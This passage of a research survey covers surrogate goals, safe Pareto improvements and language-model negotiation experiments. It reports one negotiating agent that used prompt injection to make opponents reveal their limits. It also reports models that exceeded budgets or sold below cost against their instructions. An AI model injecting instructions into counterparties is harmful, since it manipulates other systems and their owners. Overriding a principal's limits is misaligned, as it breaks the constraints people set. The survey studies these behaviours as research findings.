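Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players burn some of their own payoff. This makes more improvements possible, because raising one player's payoff may unavoidably raise the other's by an amount that would change the game's structure. In randomly generated games, these extensions, especially payments between players, produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld did not test learning agents or language models.

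### What a surrogate goal requires

A surrogate goal must first be credible. Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent really has the goal of preventing it. Bob has a reason to cheat, because he would like his agent to refuse Alice's demand once the threat is harmless to him. He has to convince her that he won't override the goal. If she thinks the goal is a ruse, she will threaten to run the ads instead, and Baumann notes that Bob is then no worse off than without the goal. Baumann expects credibility to be easier to achieve for AI systems than for people, because a threatener may be able to simulate the agent, and developers can build in the goal from the start.

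Threats against the surrogate goal must also be about as attractive to make as threats against the original one. Alice will keep threatening to run ads if they are less attractive, and Bob will face more extortion if they are more attractive. Baumann also warns that if a surrogate goal makes threatening less profitable overall, threateners might punish whoever adopts it by harming what the principal really values.

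Burning $100 may not cost Alice exactly as much as spending $100 on ads. If the ads also brought her $30 of new business, their net cost would be only $70, and she would prefer them to burning the money. She also knows her own costs better than Bob does. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models this problem for costs such as damage to the threatener's reputation.

One remedy is to give threateners a small incentive to target the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes policies under which an agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an original threat that would cost the threatener more. For example, Bob's agent might treat a threat to burn $90 like a threat to spend $100 on ads. Alternatively, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about ads. But if Alice then ignored the surrogate goal out of incompetence,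 the agent would refuse those threats more often than Bob wanted.

The surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. Baumann's original example was a goal to prevent any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing, which would hardly ever matter unless someone made a threat. An agent that dislikes burning money could waste effort stopping people who burn it for their own reasons. Baumann suggests a goal that applies only to threats, but the agent would then have the difficult task of distinguishing threats from ordinary offers of trade.

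A threatener might also attack the original and surrogate goals together to make a threat bigger. Baumann therefore prefers surrogate goals without an upper limit, so that a threatener can instead make a bigger sphere or, in Bob's case, burn more money.

### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that principals cannot or will not assign probabilities to what their agents will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether principals who do assign such probabilities would also want safe Pareto improvements. In one of their examples, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

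| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each principal is confident that the other will yield, both submit programs that accept only their own principal's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. Letting the programs read each other's code does not prevent this, because each principal chooses a program before seeing the other's.

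DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage to the programs. A renegotiation program computes what both sides' default programs would do against each other. If the outcome would be wasteful, the renegotiation program proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides, such as slot 3. If the other program proposes the same replacement, it plays its part. Otherwise it follows its default.

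A renegotiation program does at least as well as its default unless others respond to it more harshly because it renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who are certain others won't do this always weakly prefer some renegotiation program to one that does not renegotiate.

The two programs could still propose different replacements, which would recreate the original problem. In a second version, each program instead announces a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, players are always willing to use programs that together guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome.

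In the meeting example, this guarantee gives each player 1, the payoff from slot 3. The first player can safely offer slot 3 because the second player gets 1 from it, the same as it would get by giving in and accepting slot 1. The offer therefore doesn't reward the second player for holding out. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their approach cannot guarantee more than this, so the players may still disagree over which better deal is fair.

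### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar to surrogate goals, but argued that it fails because an agent that comes to care about a surrogate, such as platinum spheres, has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal or to stop caring about it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, though he admits that it is unclear how to implement this. The problem seems less serious for a delegated agent whose principal can prevent it from changing its own goals.

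A more practical objection is that people may take more risks when conflict costs them less. If Bob knows that a refusal can no longer hurt him, he may tell his agent to refuse more often. Alice then gains less from surrogate threats and has a reason to return to the ads. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this:

- An agent's demands are the same as if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement.
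- Its demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

The second condition can fail when the first holds. For example, an agent that expects the other side to take part might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side does. It would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known the other side would not take part. The Center has not settled which condition is necessary. If the second is, an agent should probably adopt its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, so that whoever makes the decision still has something to lose from a threat.

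Oesterheld also points out that a safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, but not necessarily better than the many other commitments a principal could make. Bob, for example, might do better still by committing his agent never to give in. One possible reply is to treat the decisions separately, adopting the surrogate goal first and considering other commitments afterwards. Another is to find improvements that work for any program a player might have chosen, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do.

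Their assumptions about beliefs are also open to question. An agent might look only at whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against everyone who does. The Center also points out a flaw in the second version of the renegotiation program, which offers its fallback outcome even to opponents that have become more aggressive. Opponents therefore have little to lose by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

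### Installing the goal in a language model

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published a study of surrogate goals, on which they knew of no earlier experiments. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as the models would to an ordinary threat of the same cost.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the default version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The model must recommend giving in or refusing.

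In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Installing a surrogate goal in such a model would be trivial, because it would refuse ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a long prompt with examples of when giving in is rational, which made the models' responses more varied.

They also found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The theory did not predict this, since it assumes that an agent ignores a threat to do something harmless unless its principal has given it a reason to care. A model that gives in to any threat is easy to extort, because a threatener can choose whichever threat is easiest to carry out.

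Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary text, where people seldom make threats that the target doesn't care about. If someone threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has some reason to mind. The experimenters added explicit instructions to ignore such threats, so the models' behaviour in the main experiment was partly due to the prompt.

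They compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on surrogate threats paired with responses to the matching default threats.
- **Three separate steps** had the model first decide whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and finally respond to the rewritten text.
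- **Three steps with trained translation** used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step starts with a fresh prompt, so the model makes the final decision without information about the surrogate goal. If the prompt revealed that the threat was harmless, the model might be more likely to refuse. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model will respond as it would to the ordinary threat.

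Oesterheld and colleagues did all the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. For the second method, they trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They also trained the model to respond to default threats as before and to refuse pointless ones. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on responses from the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5's responses never mentioned surrogate goals or burning money, so the model learned to answer a threat to burn money as if it were a different threat.

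### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, let p be the original model's probability of giving in to the default threat, and q the modified model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. The measure of success was the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios, with zero meaning a perfect match. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference between p and q of about 3 percentage points, since √0.001 is about 0.03. But the average would also be about 0.001 if p and q matched perfectly in 100 of the 101 scenarios and differed by 32 percentage points in the other.

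Oesterheld and colleagues estimated p and q from about 20 responses each, which biases the squared difference between them upward. If p and q were both one half, chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.025, as if the model's behaviour had changed by 16 percentage points. They therefore subtracted an estimate of this sampling error from each squared difference. The corrected figures are right on average, but they can be negative when p and q are very close.

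Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and the three-step method did almost as well. The single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to default threats, with negative estimates for several models, whereas the single prompt changed them considerably.

Fine-tuning's narrow lead over the three-step method is weak evidence that it works better. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite surrogate threats, so the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The evidence that both methods outperform the single prompt is stronger.

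### Side effects

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the models had started to protect money from burning in general. They wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house with cash inside. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that a model would act to save the money.

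| Method | Typical change in probability |
|---|---|
| **Three separate steps** | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| **Single prompt, with reasoning** | A little over 5 |
| **Fine-tuning** | About 9 |
| **Single prompt, without reasoning** | More than 10 |

The three-step method does best here because it leaves the original text alone unless it detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the new behaviour can spread to situations that merely look similar. On pointless threats, the three-step method and fine-tuning generally did well, while the effect of the single prompt varied by model.

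Fine-tuning and the three-step method caused little or no loss on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but the similarly capable GPT-4 had no such drop. The single prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness.

Finally, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether the methods changed the models' stated values, such as their willingness to defer to experts or their desire for power, and found little or no change. But they had to discard every statement that any of the models refused to answer, which left only 197 of 2,200. The remaining statements are probably the least sensitive, so the test might have missed a change in the models' more controversial attitudes.

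Overall, the three-step method seems the best of the four. It comes close to fine-tuning on surrogate threats and interferes least with everything else.

### No threatener took part

The threats in this experiment were fixed pieces of text, so no agent chose whether to threaten the original goal or the surrogate one, or learned which worked better. The models also did not have to convince anyone that they had a surrogate goal. The experiment therefore shows that developers can install the behaviour a surrogate goal requires, but not that doing so makes bargaining safer.

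The three-step method may be easier to make credible than fine-tuning. It consists of a few prompts and a little code, which a threatener could read and run if it had access to the same model. It would be harder to tell from a fine-tuned model's weights what the model had learned. But Bob could remove the first two steps as easily as he added them, so Alice would still need proof that he was running the version she had inspected.

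Also, the models could only give in or refuse. A real agent threatened with negative ads might prepare a positive campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Threats can also affect third parties. If the negative ads would hurt Bob's suppliers too, the suppliers might press him to give in, but they would have no reason to if Alice threatened only to burn her own money.

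GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were several generations old when the study appeared, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. Newer models might detect and rewrite threats more reliably, but might also refuse more often to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. It reports from informal experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even with a good deal of explanation.

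A more direct test would give Alice's role to a second language model that can choose either threat, decide whether to carry it out, and learn from many encounters. Experimenters could compare agents with and without the surrogate goal, and vary how much of the agent's code and prompts Alice can inspect. If the theory is right, Alice should switch to threatening to burn money and win as many concessions as before, while Bob should lose less because she no longer runs the ads.

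## Agents that must agree on which deal to strike

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can rely on each other have little left to negotiate, because mutual cooperation is the obvious deal. But negotiators often face several deals that are better for everyone than no deal, and each side prefers a different one. For example, if a seller would accept as little as $50 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, both gain at any price in between, but they can still fail to agree on one.

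Code-reading, contracts and repeated play can make almost any of these deals stable, so they don't help the players choose among them. Two programs that each accept only their owner's favourite deal will reach no agreement if those favourites differ. In the game of chicken, Hutter's agents did little better than ordinary learners, even though they could see each other's policies. Surrogate goals can make a failed negotiation less harmful, but they don't determine who gets what.

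### When fair rules disagree

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. In their simplest example, two people, Row and Column, want to go to a concert together, but Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky.

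| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by cheating, since each only wants to go where the other goes. Suppose they follow a random device, visible to both, that chooses Bach with probability p. Row's expected payoff is then 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and Column's is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

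The two players could choose p fairly with a welfare function, which scores each outcome for the pair. Economists have proposed several such functions, and these give different values of p.

| Rule | What it maximises | Probability of Bach | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The sum of the payoffs | 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Nash solution** | The product of the players' gains over having no deal | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
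| **Equal gains (egalitarian)** | The smaller of the two gains | 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players get 0 without a deal, so the Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². It is largest when p is one half, which gives the players 3 and 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes gains proportional to the most each player could get (4 and 2), gives the same payoffs.

All these rules are impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change the result. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant does not change the value of p under the Nash solution, but it can change the value under equal gains. For instance, if Column's payoffs were twice as large, equal gains would also require a coin toss, which would give each player 3 on average.

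Suppose Row's agent follows the Nash solution, Column's agent follows equal gains, and both watch the same coin. On heads, Row's agent chooses Bach and Column's chooses Stravinsky, so both get nothing. On tails, both choose Stravinsky and each gets 2. Each averages 1, which is less than either player would get if both agents followed the same one of these rules. If Row's agent were utilitarian instead, the two agents' choices would never match.

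Each agent would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself, and each can defend its rule as fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It need not arise in a symmetric version of the game, where the two players get 3 and 2 from Bach, and 2 and 3 from Stravinsky. Choosing between them with a fair coin then gives each player 2.5 on average, which is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

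### Training agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, a learner with no explicit welfare function, and a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich. The tit-for-tat agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a welfare function the experimenter chooses. It also learns a policy that minimises the other agent's reward, and uses this policy as punishment if the other agent departs from the cooperative one.

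The agents played four games. In two of them, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, cooperation has one obvious meaning. The third was the concert game, played repeatedly, and the fourth was a new version of the Coin Game with two types of coin. Players can pick up a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one player gains more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can pick up a "disagreement coin". Always taking cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but a rule that also accounts for equality lets the player who gains less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

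In the first two games, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated with each other. In the two bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together when both used the same welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones. LOLA agents had trouble in the concert game too, because some pairs had learned to meet at Bach and others at Stravinsky.

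The remedy was to give each agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from its set and picks again at random if the other agent seems to be following a different one in the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in its set. Stastny and colleagues call this policy norm-adaptive. The table gives scores for the new Coin Game, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the agents did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

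| First agent's rule | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: total reward and equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total reward and equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst score, 0.12, came from two inflexible agents with different rules. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69. But when the two inflexible agents swapped rules, they scored 0.92. This is probably because the advantaged player then followed the more equal rule, so each agent would concede more than the other's rule required.

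A flexible agent, which will accept either rule, ends up following its opponent's rule if the opponent accepts only one. A principal who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to submit a stubborn agent that accepts only the principal's preferred rule. Two stubborn agents can get nothing if they insist on different rules.

No design removes this tension entirely. Suppose Row's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that pays Row 4 and Column 1, while Column's agent plays its part in one that pays each of them 2. Row can't earn more than 2 against Column's agent, or it would have had a reason to deviate from the second equilibrium. By the same argument, Column can't earn more than 1. At best, each gets what it would have got by accepting the other's equilibrium. An agent that reaches efficient deals with both kinds of opponent can't be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some opponent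 can exploit it.

The experiments simplified the problem. Stastny and colleagues wrote the list of welfare functions by hand, and each agent knew the other's rewards exactly. Real negotiators may disagree about the facts as well as about fairness, and may have reasons to misreport what a deal is worth to them.

### Diplomacy without a winner

An early test with language models used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers exchange private messages and fight over 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins, so the players cannot all gain at once. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring. Each year, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

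Players now benefit from disarming, but doing so also tempts their neighbours to attack. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board, mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium if the other players punish anyone who attacks. They also proved that when two players border the same neutral centre, there are two efficient equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which it gets the centre. Players who want to disarm must therefore first agree on who gets which centres.

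Mukobi and colleagues tested six models, putting the same model in all seven seats for five games of ten years. GPT-4 scored highest, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a policy of random moves on the geometric mean of the players' points. Allowing more rounds of messages tended to raise the score.

The GPT-4 agents hardly bargained. In one game, Austria announced a move into Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria let Turkey have it. Agents this accommodating rarely fail to reach a deal, but they are easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to seize their supply centres, and then disarmed to collect the points. A single exploiter could profit this way. The GPT-4 agents kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had started attacking.

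These models are now very old. The games are also a weak test of normative disagreement, because seven copies of one model presumably have similar ideas of a fair division.

### A contest between prompts

Later studies involved many principals. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, making about 120,000 negotiations in all. The later journal version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work.

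All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the prompts. Another model rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. But warm agents got less out of the deals they made, while dominant agents got more.

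The winning prompt instructed its agent to analyse both sides' priorities at length before negotiating and to keep that analysis hidden. The agent reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the contest, so most agents must have failed to reach a deal in about a fifth or more of theirs. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to make its opponents reveal what they would accept. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 per cent, which hurt its overall ranking.

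Other evidence suggests that prompts matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that Imas and colleagues found more varied outcomes in an experimental market where people wrote prompts for their own agents than when people negotiated directly.

### Strong models against weak ones

Testing whether a better model gets a better deal requires varying the model while keeping the instructions the same. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and itself, for 50 products with five buyer budgets.

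More capable models generally got better prices in both roles. OpenAI's o3 did best overall and GPT-3.5 did worst. The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Bargaining hard did not always raise total profit. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and sales volume, and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Some buyers also exceeded their budgets and some sellers sold below cost, against their instructions.

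In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The pairs agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and earned 95.4 per cent of the possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. Each developer's best model earned more of the possible profit than its weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the best models never did.

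Who got the larger share depended more on the developer than on the model's strength. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Within one family, the stronger model took more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2. Strength did not reliably predict shares between families. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27 per cent as a seller against the other developers' best models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48.

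The Qwen models favoured buyers even when negotiating against themselves, so their result seems to reflect a consistent leaning rather than a lack of skill. Models from different developers may therefore have different ideas of a reasonable split, much as Stastny and colleagues' agents did. But these models nearly always reached a deal, so their leanings affected the terms more than the chance of agreement.

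### Buying and selling for real people

The closest thing to a field trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods.

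Anthropic ran four copies of the market and carried out the deals from only one. In that copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the agents struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

People with Opus closed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The estimates could overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising trades.

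The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals, and rated them as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The employees were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, which probably made the market friendlier than most.

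People may also be reluctant to give an agent this much freedom. In an experiment with 243 participants, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that groups' gains from trading rose significantly only when an AI could act for them. But just 19 per cent of participants liked that option best, while 44 per cent preferred an AI that only gave advice. The advice was as good, but people often changed or ignored it.

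### First offers, outside options and delay

Bargaining theory makes fairly definite predictions about what should affect a deal. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize of 1. Each round of delay multiplies player i's payoff by a discount factor δᵢ below 1, so a higher δᵢ means more patience. Let x be what player 1 gets when proposing, and y what player 2 gets when proposing. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. This gives

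x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

The players agree in the first round. If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1, who proposes first, gets about 0.53, a small advantage. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.4, player 1 gets about 0.94. Patience should therefore matter a great deal, and going first should matter little when both players are patient.

Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors, and these explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their experiment produced. Who made the first offer mattered little. Both results fit the theory, but the length of the negotiations does not. Although private information about demand makes some delay rational in their game, the theory predicts an average of only 1.25 rounds, and the models took 2.98. Net of the cost of waiting, the models achieved 66.2 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96.4 per cent in theory. The most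 capable models took the longest, apparently because they tested more offers before settling.

In theory, a player who knows the other side's preferences should use that knowledge, and an absurd opening offer should have no lasting effect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably get better deals as a result. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

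First offers had an even stronger effect in a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had 100 customer agents look for meals or building work among 300 business agents. Given a short list of the best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But in a separate test with several proposals, every model chose the first to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting prices. Customers' gains also fell when there were 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

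Outside options are what the players can get elsewhere if the talks fail. Under the Nash solution, the bicycle seller and buyer in the opening example would settle on $75, halfway between $50 and $100. If someone else offers the seller $70, only the $30 between $70 and $100 is left to divide, so the price should rise to $85.

Language models have been poor at using such leverage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated as buyers and sellers, with strong or weak alternatives and more or less time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. People adapted to their situation much better. The paper also found no improvement with better models, but it tested only four, all from 2025 or earlier. Liang and Xu tested newer models but gave them no outside options, so their study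 doesn't show whether this weakness persists.

### Prompts instead of commitments

In the theory of delegated bargaining, a principal commits its agent to a program, a renegotiation rule or a surrogate goal, which the other side can check before responding. In the language-model studies, principals or experimenters mostly wrote prompts, which the other side usually could not read, and nothing bound an agent until it accepted a deal.

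Liang and Xu's discount factors come closest to a commitment. A principal who loses money with every day of delay can still tell its agent to negotiate as if waiting cost almost nothing. In Rubinstein's model, this would always increase the principal's share if the other side believed it. The experimenters made it believable by announcing both discount factors to both agents. In an ordinary market, any principal could claim to be patient, so the other side would have little reason to believe it. Even with the announcement, the most profitable discount factor varied with the language model and its role, so the agents did not respond to patience exactly as the theory predicts.

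Ordinary instructions to be tough had less effect. In Project Deal, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for those prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Language models probably agree more often than Stastny and colleagues' stubborn learners because they are free to give way. The models did not have to hold to one idea of a fair split, so their high rates of agreement are not evidence against the prediction that incompatible commitments lead to conflict. The same freedom lets a weak agent accept a bad price without its owner noticing. An owner who did notice could use software to reject any deal that gave them less than a fixed share. If the other side did the same and the two shares added up to more than the whole, the agents could not reach a deal, however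 skilfully they negotiated.
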